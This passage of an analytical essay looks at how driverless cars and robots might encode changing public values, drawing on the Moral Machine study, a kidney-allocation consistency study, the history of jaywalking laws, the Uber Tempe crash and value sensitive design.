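| Ana | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Adults |
| Ben | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Adults |
| Chloe | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | Child |
| Average | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | Child |

Averaging the voters' weights saves the child, although a majority vote would probably save the adults. Voters whose answers are very predictable have large weights, so they have more influence on the average. Perhaps firm views should count for more, but that is a moral position, and choosing to average the weights means adopting it.

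Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once the averaging is done. Any rule that treats all voters and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, will select the option with the highest average score, possibly in a tie. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends this result to other ways of comparing options. It also points out that nobody should be able to gain by lying about their preferences or voting several times, which is hard to prevent on a public website.

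The batch contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each, which is few for a model with 23 features. In simulations with only ten features, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues report that later work made better predictions from the Moral Machine data by assuming that voters resemble one another, so that each person's answers help to fit everyone's model.

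Noothigattu and colleagues also tested whether the averaged model picks the same winner as a full vote among the individual models. It did so in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore closely approximates a vote among the models, but the test can't show whether the models accurately represent the voters. Some visitors may have been poorly informed or clicked carelessly. Noothigattu and colleagues believe that averaging cancels out much of this noise, but whether it does depends on the kind of noise.

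Even with perfect models, some people can lose every time under voting. Suppose 60% of voters would spare pedestrians, 40% would spare passengers, and all hold their views equally strongly. The car would spare the pedestrians in every such crash, rather than in 60% of them. The title of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) refers to this worry.

### The German rule on personal features

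A government can also decide that some preferences shouldn't count, however popular they are. Germany did so before Awad and colleagues published their results. In 2016, the federal transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission of lawyers, scientists, and representatives of industry and the churches, led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out 20 rules. If an accident is unavoidable, according to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research body, "any distinction between individuals based on personal features" is impermissible. The features it lists are age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. On 23 August 2017, the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

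Another of the commission's rules puts human life before animal life, as the public does. Awad and colleagues read the commission as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But the commission's ban on distinguishing between people by personal features clashes with one of the three strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data, which is to spare the young. The four characters that visitors spared most often were the baby, the little girl, the little boy and the pregnant woman. Visitors also favoured women over men and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

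Awad and colleagues say that a government which gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. They don't conclude that Germany should change its rule. Their point is good political advice, but it doesn't settle which side is right. If the popular preference for executives over homeless people looks like prejudice, a designer needs a reason other than popularity to treat the preference for children differently.

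The two approaches can be combined. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest building in ethical or legal principles over time and using the vote only for cases the principles don't resolve. In Germany, engineers would have to remove age, gender, fitness and anything else the rule covers from the model. The vote would then decide much less, based on remaining features such as the number of people and whether they were crossing legally.

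### What crash dilemmas leave out

Few drivers ever face a choice like the ones on the website, and critics argue that driverless cars won't either. But even a dilemma that never happens can help a designer find a fault in a policy quickly and without a road test. For example, a car told to minimise total injury might be unable to avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. It would hit the one with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Many people would find this unfair, since he would be worse off for having taken care.

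Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects to using people's answers to crash dilemmas to control cars, because a dilemma presents one decision with known results, whereas a driverless car makes a long series of decisions under uncertainty. She expects many cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which, roughly, the car assigns probabilities to the possible states of its surroundings, estimates how much reward each action will bring now and later, and acts. It then takes new sensor readings and revises the probabilities. To teach such a system the answer to a trolley problem, engineers would have to run the scene hundreds or thousands of times with the right answer already marked. Roff thinks surveys can't provide that answer, because they show only what people think. She would rather examine the objectives that engineers give the system.

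Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, adds that trolley cases rest on assumptions that are in tension. The Moral Machine's car, for instance, has too little control to stop but enough to choose exactly whom it kills. He also argues that trolley cases are framed as moral problems when a political answer is needed. He thinks the hard questions come from mundane situations such as crosswalks, where a city has to balance competing interests in a way that works for everybody.

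Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, likewise argue that cars distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, and that designers can't avoid deciding how to distribute it by programming the car to brake. Suppose, for example, that a car has to pass between a truck and a cyclist. It can stay in the middle of the gap or keep closer to the cyclist.

| Crashes per 100 million passes | In the middle | Closer to the cyclist |
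|---|---|---|
| With the truck | 300 | 100 |
| With the cyclist | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 400 | 300 |

Keeping closer to the cyclist prevents 100 crashes but doubles the number that involve cyclists, who never agreed to the trade-off. Risk management, the usual alternative to crash dilemmas, multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by a number for how bad it is. The car should stay in the middle if a crash with the cyclist counts as more than twice as bad as one with the truck, and move closer to the cyclist if it counts as less. Somebody has to choose that number, but it is at least visible, and engineers can change it if people come to care more about cyclists.

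The critics are right about most of what a car does. Awad and colleagues concede that it is technologically unrealistic to assume that a car recognizes the characters perfectly and that outcomes are certain, but they did so to keep the experiment manageable. A designer can't use a preference for sparing children to decide how fast a car should drive past a school, which was the open question after the collision in Santa Monica. Public opinion may still matter. Researchers could ask people how much room a car should leave beside a cyclist instead of what it should do when its brakes fail, and the answers would be easier to use. They would still need to know whether people would give the same answers again.

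### Asking the same question ten times

The Moral Machine software drew most dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so visitors almost never saw the same one twice, and the study can't show how consistent anyone was. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured consistency directly in *Moral Change or Noise?*, but for decisions about allocating donated kidneys.

Their participants compared two imaginary patients and decided who should get the only available kidney. The description of each patient covered eight features:

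- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- years on the waiting list
- hours the patient could work afterwards
- drinking before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity
- chance of rejecting the kidney

Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Six scenarios came up twice in every session, with the features reordered and the patients sometimes swapped between sides so that people wouldn't recognise them. Participants could do up to five sessions, so they could see each repeated scenario up to ten times.

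The six scenarios varied in difficulty. In one of the easier ones, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only ten, but B did better on all seven of the other features. In the hardest, four features favoured patient A and the other four favoured patient B.

Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results cover the 404 who completed at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. People who stay in a repetitive study may be more careful than those who drop out, so the real level of inconsistency could be higher. The sample is still large for this kind of work. Earlier kidney allocation studies by Boerstler and co-authors had fewer than 50 participants.

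Keswani and colleagues define a person's response stability for a scenario as

response stability = (number of times the person gave their more common answer) ÷ (number of times they saw the scenario)

The score ranges from 0.5 to 1. The paper's text describes it the other way round, but the formula counts matching answers. Subtracting the score from 1 gives response instability, which is how often a person answers the same question differently on different occasions. Response instability averaged between about 6% and 20%, depending on the scenario, and was higher for difficult scenarios.

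Instability of 20% is high, given that someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 34 to 38% over six to ten repeats. The coin-tosser's average is below 50% because whichever answer came up more often would count as their usual one. On the hardest scenarios, then, participants' answers were more than half as unstable as random guesses.

The inconsistency was partly systematic. People changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested that they found the two patients nearly equal, when they took more features into account, and, to a smaller extent, when they took longer to decide. A person who thinks two patients have almost equal claims might reasonably choose either, and so could change their answer without changing their moral view. Forcing a choice between two options hides the fact that the person sees them as nearly equal.

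### Harder people to predict

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models from two sessions tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split the participants at the median, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their models were. They classed 147 people as stable on both measures and 153 as unstable on both. A median split labels about half of the people unstable however consistent everyone is, so the size of the unstable group is weak evidence of how common instability is.

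The difference in predictability is more meaningful. When the researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of one person's answers and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's pooled answers, though it made more errors than the small network for every group.

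Some of this gap is unavoidable. If a person answers A four times out of five, even the best possible prediction is wrong 20% of the time. But for the group unstable on both measures, predictions also got worse as more questions passed after training. This happened with models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and the trend narrowly missed statistical significance for the second. Steady random noise would make predictions equally bad throughout, so the way these people chose was probably changing.

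The researchers also report that this group kept changing how much importance it gave different features. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise. A model fitted to 60 answers will also vary somewhat between sessions even if the person hasn't changed.

### A change of mind or just noise

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each see one scenario twice in every session and answer as follows.

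| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Response stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, A | A, B | A, A | B, A | A, A | 0.8 |
| Ben | A, A | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B | 0.8 |
| Chloe | A, A | A, A | A, B | B, B | B, B | 0.5 |

Ana and Ben have the same response stability score because each answered A eight times and B twice, but Ana's two Bs look like slips, while Ben may have changed his mind. Chloe gets the lowest possible score, even though she seems to have changed her mind only once, halfway through, and kept to the new view. Response stability measures how often people repeat an answer, so finding out why their answers varied requires looking at the order in which they gave them.

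Even the order of the answers can be misleading. If Ben's two Bs had fallen at random among his ten answers, they would both have come last one time in 45. The 132 people who finished all five sessions produced 792 such sequences, so a few could easily look like Ben's by chance. Both of his Bs also came from the same sitting, and he might have been tired that evening.

Keswani and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their data. Many of the people with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Fatigue could explain this, since looking only at the most important feature saves effort. But making many choices might also have helped them work out what they cared about. A designer should ignore the change if it came from fatigue and follow it if it came from reflection, but the choices look the same in both cases.

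Fatigue of this kind would also be a problem for the vote. Random errors by different people partly cancel out in an average, but if thousands of tired people all overlook the same minor considerations, their errors skew the result in the same direction.

To get better evidence that someone changed their mind after careful thought, researchers could start by asking for reasons. Suppose Ben used to spare passengers and now spares pedestrians, and he explains that pedestrians never agreed to the risk. That reason might also apply to cyclists, so he should want the car to leave them more room, and researchers could check whether he does. They could ask him again on another day, when he isn't tired, to see whether his new answer persists. They could also show him his old and new answers together and ask which one he stands by.

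Each of these checks can fail. People sometimes invent reasons afterwards, a new answer can persist out of habit, and someone shown two conflicting answers may defend the latest one to avoid looking foolish. Self-reports were also unreliable in the kidney study, where participants who finished all five sessions scored how much each feature had influenced them. The scores matched choices worst for the people with the most stable answers, who said they used more features than their choices suggested. Still, if Ben passed all the checks, it would be unreasonable to keep treating his new answer as noise.

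The distinction affects how an engineer should use the data. Averaging Ben's ten answers gives A, while following his latest gives B. If the car always follows the latest answers, its behaviour may change because someone had a bad evening. If it weights all answers equally, it may lag far behind a real change in values. Suppose a city surveys its residents every year, and a clear majority says A for eight years before an equally large majority says B. An equal average would need eight years of B majorities to reach a tie.

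### From two weeks to several years

The kidney study lasted up to two weeks, and participants who completed all five sessions took an average of just over eight days (201 hours). That is long enough to measure how much people's answers vary when little in their lives has changed, but much too short to show how a society's views on traffic develop. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. Their participants were also laypeople judging imaginary patients, so we can't assume the 6 to 20% range applies to dilemmas about cyclists or crosswalks.

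A short study helps interpret a long one. If researchers asked the same people about a driving dilemma five years apart and 10% changed their answer, that might be no more than the ordinary inconsistency people show within two weeks. To find out, they would have to ask each question more than once in each round and compare the change over five years with the change over a few days.

Random changes in individual answers are less of a problem when measuring whole populations. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people choose A in one survey. If about 60 of them switch to B the next time and about 60 others switch to A, the total for A is still about 600. Random switching would not easily explain a fall to 500. A change in who answered could, and that is a serious risk with a website that anyone can visit. Repeating the Moral Machine today might attract different people than it did in 2016, so the results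 could shift even if nobody had changed their mind.

Researchers might repeat the survey because circumstances have changed so much. Awad and colleagues recorded what people thought before driverless cars were common, and expected that preferences might well change once the cars' decisions had killed people whose names the public knew. They offered their data as a baseline for measuring that change. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to ask a similar mix of people the same questions, and preferably add some about the choices cars make every day.

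## How values and norms change on roads and around robots

If surveys taken years apart showed that people wanted different things from a driverless car, an engineer would still have to work out what had changed. The car would need different priorities if residents had come to care more about pedestrians, but a different speed setting if they cared as much as before and now thought 20 miles per hour was the right speed. In *Design for value change*, Van de Poel (2018) proposed a classification of such changes. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) describe a version with five kinds in *Value Change and Technological Design*.

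### Five kinds of change

| What changes | Example with vehicles or robots | What an engineer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability, which hardly figured in early car design | Add something the objective never contained |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Neighbours' sleep, once robotaxis started parking together at night | Measure something nobody had recorded |
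| Priorities shift | Protecting people outside the car as well as those inside | Change the weights or the order of the rules |
| The meaning of a value shifts | Privacy around a household robot with a camera | Change what counts as a violation |
| The practical requirements shift | The Welsh speed limit, which fell from 30 to 20 | Change a number or a rule |

The example about sleep comes from August 2024, when neighbours of a Waymo car park in San Francisco complained that empty cars were honking at one another during the night. The neighbours had always valued sleep, but it had little to do with car design until empty cars began to manoeuvre around each other at four in the morning. Van Der Weij and colleagues describe the same pattern with wind turbines. Engineers designed them for sustainability, and health became relevant when studies found that the noise was troubling people who lived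 nearby.

Van Der Weij and colleagues use the shift in car design as an example of changed priorities. Designers originally concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, and gradually paid more attention to cyclists and pedestrians. But Van Der Weij and colleagues admit that this history also fits the last row of the table, because "safety" may have come to include bystanders. The categories can overlap, so they are more a checklist for designers than a strict classification. Asking which description fits is still useful, because reordering two rules can disrupt many other decisions, while redefining a term within one rule may not.

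All five differ from a conflict between values, which can last for decades without anybody changing their mind. For example, half the residents of a street may want fast traffic while the other half want easy crossings. In practice, change and conflict are hard to separate. The best-documented change of norms on the road began as a conflict that one side won.

### How crossing the street became an offence

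In American cities around 1910, people walked wherever they liked in the street, and children played there. Norton (2007) argues in *Street Rivals* that most people, including many motorists, thought anyone who drove faster than a horse was solely responsible for any harm that resulted. Judges mostly agreed. The typical state speed limit in cities was 10 miles per hour in 1906. Efforts to make people cross at corners nearly always failed.

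Norton estimates that traffic killed probably well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians. The two obvious remedies were to slow cars down or to get people out of their way. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a device that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles per hour. The local car trade paid for a large campaign against the proposal and voters rejected it overwhelmingly, but the petition frightened the industry. Its leaders concluded that they had to change people's idea of what a street was for.

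Passing rules had not worked. Cities painted crosswalks, but most pedestrians ignored them. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit them with parasols. The industry and its allies had more success with the insult "jaywalker", which safety campaigns spread. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was somebody who didn't know how to walk in a city. In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock street courtrooms and lectured them before a crowd. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, the following year, Boy Scouts handed offenders cards explaining that cutting corners had been "permissible when traffic was horse-drawn" but was now dangerous.

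Los Angeles combined the ridicule with a law. A traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft an ordinance requiring downtown pedestrians to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. It came into force in January 1925, but the local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while the club ran a publicity campaign, with talks every night on every radio station in the city. Police then blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that passers-by would turn and stare. Most offenders grinned and went back to the kerb. By the following winter, a reporter found that pedestrians were obeying the signals as drivers did, and other cities copied the ordinance.

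Manufacturers also tried to influence newspaper coverage. Their trade association gave reporters blank accident forms, collected the completed ones and sent back its own conclusions about who was to blame. The executive behind the scheme had announced the main conclusion, that pedestrians caused most accidents, before any forms came in. Norton found 124 articles from 1924 in five large newspapers that used some form of "jaywalker", slightly more than from all years through 1922.

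This is strong evidence that the industry organised a campaign and that the language changed, but weaker evidence about why people changed their behaviour, because cars were frightening regardless of the campaign. Other historians think that Americans simply preferred to drive, and the automobile club's own organiser conceded that Los Angeles was an easy place to sell the idea. Many people never accepted it, and Norton says that most pedestrians went on crossing wherever they thought it was safe.

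The whistles show why it is hard to infer a society's values from its behaviour. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri to distinguish what people believe is right from what they think other people believe is right. A crowd laughing at a jaywalker directly affects only the second belief. In an extreme case, everybody in a group follows a norm they privately dislike because they expect the others to disapprove if they break it. A network trained on video of a street corner in 1926 would have learned to expect people to wait at the signal, but the video could not have shown how many of them thought that the street still belonged to them.

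### What California and New York changed

In 2021, California's governor vetoed a bill to decriminalise jaywalking, then signed a similar one in 2022, according to Planetizen's *Jaywalking Decriminalized in California*. The second bill, AB 2147 (the Freedom to Walk Act), took effect on 1 January 2023. In *Ting Bill Reforming California’s Jaywalking Laws Signed By The Governor* (2022), the Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting said the act "legalizes safe street crossings".

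The legal change was narrower than that, because the rules about where and when pedestrians may cross stayed in the Vehicle Code. According to an analysis by the California Senate, the bill stops police officers from enforcing those rules unless "a reasonably careful person would realize there is an immediate danger of a collision". Officers must judge what such a person would realise, and the bill doesn't define the term. *Assembly Bill 2147 “Jaywalking”* (Ratcliffe, 2023), a training bulletin for the Sacramento police, compares the test to the ordinary standard for negligence in a civil case.

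A New York City law that took effect in February 2025 lets people cross outside a crosswalk or against the signal. They have to yield to traffic that has the right of way, though, whereas in 1910 motorists had to look out for everyone else on the street.

Concerns about policing motivated the Californian reform more than concerns about traffic. Ting complained that only certain communities faced expensive tickets and unnecessary confrontations with police. In terms of the classification, fairness had become relevant to a rule that its promoters had defended on safety grounds. Someone could support the reform and still think it foolish to cross mid-block.

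A change in enforcement can alter where people walk without altering anyone's right of way. The crossing rules in San Francisco are the same as before, but more people may now cross between intersections because they no longer fear a ticket. If so, a company that runs robotaxis there would need to change its cars, which have to predict where people will walk. Confirming this in California would require pedestrian counts.

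### The death in Tempe

Driving software can be dangerous when it assumes that people will follow the official rules. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

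Uber's software first sorted each object into a class, then assigned most classes a typical goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was to travel along it. A pedestrian near a crosswalk might be assigned the goal of crossing, but a pedestrian anywhere else was assigned no goal. The NTSB reconstructed how the software interpreted the woman in the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
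|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
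| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The word "pedestrian" never appears in the middle column. Each time the class changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It tracked her moving steadily across the road for more than four seconds but never combined her positions into a path.

That lesson is about perception, not norms. Software that had kept her earlier positions could have worked out that she was heading for the car's lane, regardless of how it classified her or whether she was crossing legally. Adding "might jaywalk" to the goals of pedestrians would not have helped, because the software never classified her as one. Uber's system could predict a mid-block crossing from a person's speed and direction, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB's final report lists the missing goal as one of three reasons for the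 wrong prediction, alongside the failure to classify her and the loss of her tracking history, although the famous sentence, read by itself, makes the missing goal sound like the whole explanation.

Rules about where people should cross a road are a poor guide to where they will. Uber's staff knew this. Its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the cars' human operators, who were trained for mid-block crossings, reported meeting them occasionally. Such crossings were therefore hardly an edge case. They didn't reflect a change in values either, because Americans had crossed that way since before there were cars, but the software didn't account for them. It similarly assumed that cyclists would ride along the lane, and that assumption did affect the prediction at 2.5 seconds.

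Several other decisions contributed to the death. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its software waited one second after recognising an emergency before braking. It would then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests. The human operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB thought that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The pedestrian had broken Arizona law and had methamphetamine in her blood. Her breach of the law may matter in court, but a car should brake just as early for a pedestrian who is breaking the law.

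After the crash, Uber changed its software to consider that pedestrians might jaywalk, to keep an object's tracking history when its class changed, and to brake to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber told investigators that in a simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber made several changes at once, so the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from expecting jaywalkers.

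### When a custom deserves to be followed

A car can be designed to expect people to break a rule without being allowed to break it itself. In February 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars whose driver-assistance software could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Many American drivers do this, and Tesla had restricted the feature to intersections where the software detected no other cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. NHTSA nonetheless regarded it as a safety defect, and Tesla disabled it with a software update.

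A human driver who rolls through an empty intersection relies on having looked properly. The Tesla feature relied on its software having detected everyone, but software can fail to identify someone as a person even when they are in plain view of the sensors, as happened with Uber's car. Rolling through saves the driver a couple of seconds, while most of the risk falls on any pedestrian the driver has missed.

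Driving with the flow of traffic is a harder case. A car doing 30 mph when everyone else is doing 40 forces other drivers to brake or overtake, so there is a safety argument for matching their speed. But a car at 40 mph carries 78% more kinetic energy than one at 30, because energy rises with the square of speed, and pedestrians don't benefit from the smoother traffic. That argument is much stronger on a freeway, where nobody is on foot, than on a street with houses.

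Robotaxi companies have been moving towards customary driving in some respects. In late 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had made its cars more assertive, after passengers and other drivers had found them timid. Some assertiveness seems harmless. A car that edges forward on its turn at a four-way stop signals that it is about to go, and a car that never does this may leave other drivers unsure when it will go. Squeezing past a pedestrian who has already stepped off the kerb is also assertive, but it works by frightening the pedestrian.

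The difference suggests a rough test, which is that a custom deserves to be followed if it helps people predict one another and if those who bear the extra risk would accept it if asked. Wide use alone is not enough. Motorists in the 1920s established their customary priority over pedestrians partly because cars could injure pedestrians, who posed no similar threat to cars. Some customs may also survive only because each driver thinks the others expect them to keep up. A company that copies a custom in thousands of cars also reinforces it, which affects what will count as normal in a few years.

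The test does not settle every case, and companies will be tempted to answer on pedestrians' behalf without asking them. When the answer is unclear, obeying the law has the advantage that the company did not write it.

### Distance and cameras around robots

Fewer laws govern robots, so unwritten norms matter more, such as how close a stranger may come. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a rare chance to measure a sudden change in this norm. Daphne Holt's group in Boston found that people kept a larger personal space during the pandemic than before, even from virtual-reality figures, which could not infect them.

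It is much less clear how long the change lasted. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whose work van de Poel summarises, thought that short-term shifts from events such as recessions eventually cancel out, while slow changes between generations accumulate. If personal distance follows the same pattern, a robot's makers could have waited for the change to pass, but nobody could have known this in 2020, and a robot that came too close would have upset people in the meantime.

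A small change in the distance people prefer can have a large effect on how a robot should behave. Suppose, with invented measurements, that a delivery robot 0.6 metres wide meets a person who takes up 0.5 metres on a pavement 2 metres wide. If each keeps to the edge, there are 0.9 metres between them, so a robot with a fixed minimum of 0.8 metres will pass. If people now want 1.2 metres, the robot can no longer pass acceptably on that pavement. An engineer who changed only the minimum distance would get a robot that stopped in front of people, when it should wait at a wider spot.

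How far people stand from each other is also only a rough guide to how far they want to be from a machine. A slow, knee-high robot may seem less threatening than a stranger, but it may seem more threatening to someone who can't tell where it will go next.

People may agree that privacy around cameras matters but mean different things by it. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers who labeled images had posted pictures from test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum to closed social media groups. One picture showed a woman on a toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the people in the test homes had agreed to the recording.

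That reply treats privacy as control over information, which is how Van Der Weij and colleagues think most people now define it. By that definition, the leak was the violation, and better security would have prevented it. They illustrate an older, spatial meaning with Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera. People found it intrusive to have dinner with someone wearing it, even when it recorded nothing.

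A household robot could therefore make people uncomfortable in their own bathroom even if it stored no images. Encrypting the data would not solve this. The robot might have to stay out of certain rooms or cover its lens with a visible shutter. Van Der Weij and colleagues take the reaction to Google Glass as a sign that some values become clear only after people have lived with a technology. This is a problem for designers, who have to write the specification before then.

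### When the machines change the custom

A fleet of machines can also change the norms around it, for example when pedestrians learn that robotaxis always give way. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, analysed that case with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

The table gives an invented version of the game. A car and a pedestrian reach the same spot at the same time, and each number is a loss in seconds. A collision counts as a loss of a million seconds for the pedestrian.

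| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian 0, car 10 | Pedestrian 1,000,000, car 100,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 10, car 10 | Pedestrian 10, car 0 |

Two of the four outcomes are stable, in the sense that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car gives way, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. Which of them happens depends on what each expects. If *p* is the chance that the car will fail to stop, the pedestrian does better by stepping out when

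1,000,000 × *p* < 10

which means that *p* has to be below one in 100,000. Suppose that one human driver in 1,000 fails to stop. Stepping out then has an expected cost of 1,000 seconds, so the pedestrian waits. If a robotaxi fails to stop only once in a million times, the expected cost is one second, and stepping out is the better choice. Neither the law nor anybody's values have changed. The custom of waiting has simply lost its reason.

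A 1925 Los Angeles ordinance gave pedestrians the right to stop cars by raising a hand where there were no signals. According to Norton, hardly anyone used it because nobody believed the cars would stop. Robotaxis that reliably stop for pedestrians could make that right usable without any change in the law.

Millard-Ball saw that this might be good for cities, since it could help orient neighbourhoods around pedestrians again, but less good for passengers. If somebody stepped out every 30 seconds and delayed the car by ten seconds each time, the car would stand still for a third of the journey. Some passengers might then go back to driving themselves.

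This prediction comes from a model that leaves out habit, politeness and the wish to set children an example, which lead many people to wait. The model also includes only one car. On a wide road, someone who steps out in front of a robotaxi may still meet a human driver in the next lane, so the effect should stay limited while most cars have human drivers. But robotaxis are easy to recognise, and pedestrians could learn to treat them differently from other traffic.

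A company could try to discourage jaywalkers by having its cars creep forward, but regular pedestrians will learn if the cars always stop. The threat would be credible only if the company let its cars hit people now and then, which nobody would defend. The company could instead ask the city for fences, more signals or stricter enforcement of the crossing rules, much as carmakers did in the 1920s. The recent reforms might then come under pressure from an industry that had unintentionally made jaywalking safer.

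### Do deep values change at all?

One might object that none of this involves a change in values. People cared about children's lives in both 1910 and 1930. On this view, people applied an old value to new circumstances, because cars were faster than horses.

The objection has serious support. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that people everywhere share the same ten basic values. According to van de Poel, this theory allows the relative importance of those values to change but has no room for new ones. Many value realists, philosophers who think values exist independently of anyone's mind, go further and hold that values themselves cannot change, and that only our beliefs about them can improve or get worse. Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good. New information or experience can then justify a change of values, as it can other changes of belief.

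The early motor age shows why it is risky to say that only the facts have changed. The Boy Scouts' cards made that claim when they told people that cutting corners had become dangerous. The people who signed the Cincinnati petitions also knew that the streets had become dangerous, but they wanted to slow the cars down. Since the same fact supported opposite rules, a city had to decide whether fast travel mattered more than free use of the street. Saying that "conditions have changed" hid this choice between values.

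The dispute about deep values matters less to a designer than one might expect, because a car's software represents safety through distances, weights, an order of rules and predictions about what people will do. All of these can go out of date while safety stays as important as ever. Even if Schwartz is right, a shift in the relative importance of two old values is enough to make a ranking wrong.

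Who should correct the machine depends on whether people's behavior or their values have changed. Engineers can discover from data that people have started to cross in new places, and update the predictions themselves. But if people have come to think that pedestrians should have priority over traffic, engineers can't learn from driving data how much delay is fair, and they have no special authority to decide it. A company that mistakes a change in values for a change in behavior will make a political choice without realizing it. It may also treat a change for the worse as progress.

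The view that values are stable could mislead designers most about the speed of change. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede thought that cultural values usually take 50 to 100 years to change without an extreme event, and Inglehart thought that they change mostly as one generation replaces another. If so, a car would be scrapped long before the values behind its design changed. But pedestrians in Los Angeles largely ignored the signs against jaywalking in 1923, and by the winter of 1925 a reporter found them obeying the signals. Their deepest values may not have changed in those two years, but a machine that still relied on predictions from 1923 would have been wrong about where they walked.

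## Designing machines for values that may change

Designers can prepare for changes in values even when they can't predict them. Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues at Delft University of Technology suggest that designers try to anticipate changes, watch for them once the machine is in use, and build machines that can cope with them. Their proposals start from an older method that takes people's values seriously, but mostly considers the values people hold at the time of design.

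### Values at the start of a design

The older method is value sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s. Its founders' introduction, *About VSD*, describes the aim as accounting for human values "in a principled and systematic manner throughout the design process". Designers combine three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual part, they work out whom the machine affects and which values are at stake. In the empirical part, they study those people, for instance by interviewing them. In the technical part, they examine how a particular design helps or hinders those values. They usually repeat the investigations, because a finding in one part can require changes to the others.

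The method also separates direct stakeholders, who use the machine, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are still affected by it. The customer waiting for a delivery robot is a direct stakeholder, and a blind pedestrian whose path it crosses is an indirect one. A company that interviewed only its customers would hear about problems such as cold food but learn very little about how its robots affect blind pedestrians.

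In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues applied a modified version of value sensitive design to a car approaching a crosswalk that it can't fully see. They computed the best policy for speeding up and braking, using the kind of probability model that Roff expects many driverless cars to rely on, and ran the policy on an experimental car on a closed course. In *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles*, Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer (2020) used the method to help set requirements for a driverless family vehicle.

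Engineers can turn a stated value into working software. But the best policy for a car at a crosswalk depends on how someone weighed the passenger's delay against the pedestrian's danger. If people later want cars to be more careful, the policy will still be optimized for the old tradeoff.

Van de Poel argued in 2018 that work on value sensitive design had paid little attention to how values may change while people adopt and use a technology. Van Der Weij and colleagues make the same criticism of related approaches, in which designers tend to establish the relevant values and their meaning at a single point in the process. A defender could reply that designers would detect such changes if they continued their repeated investigations after launch. The Delft group more or less agrees, since this is one of its proposals.

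### Writing the argument before it happens

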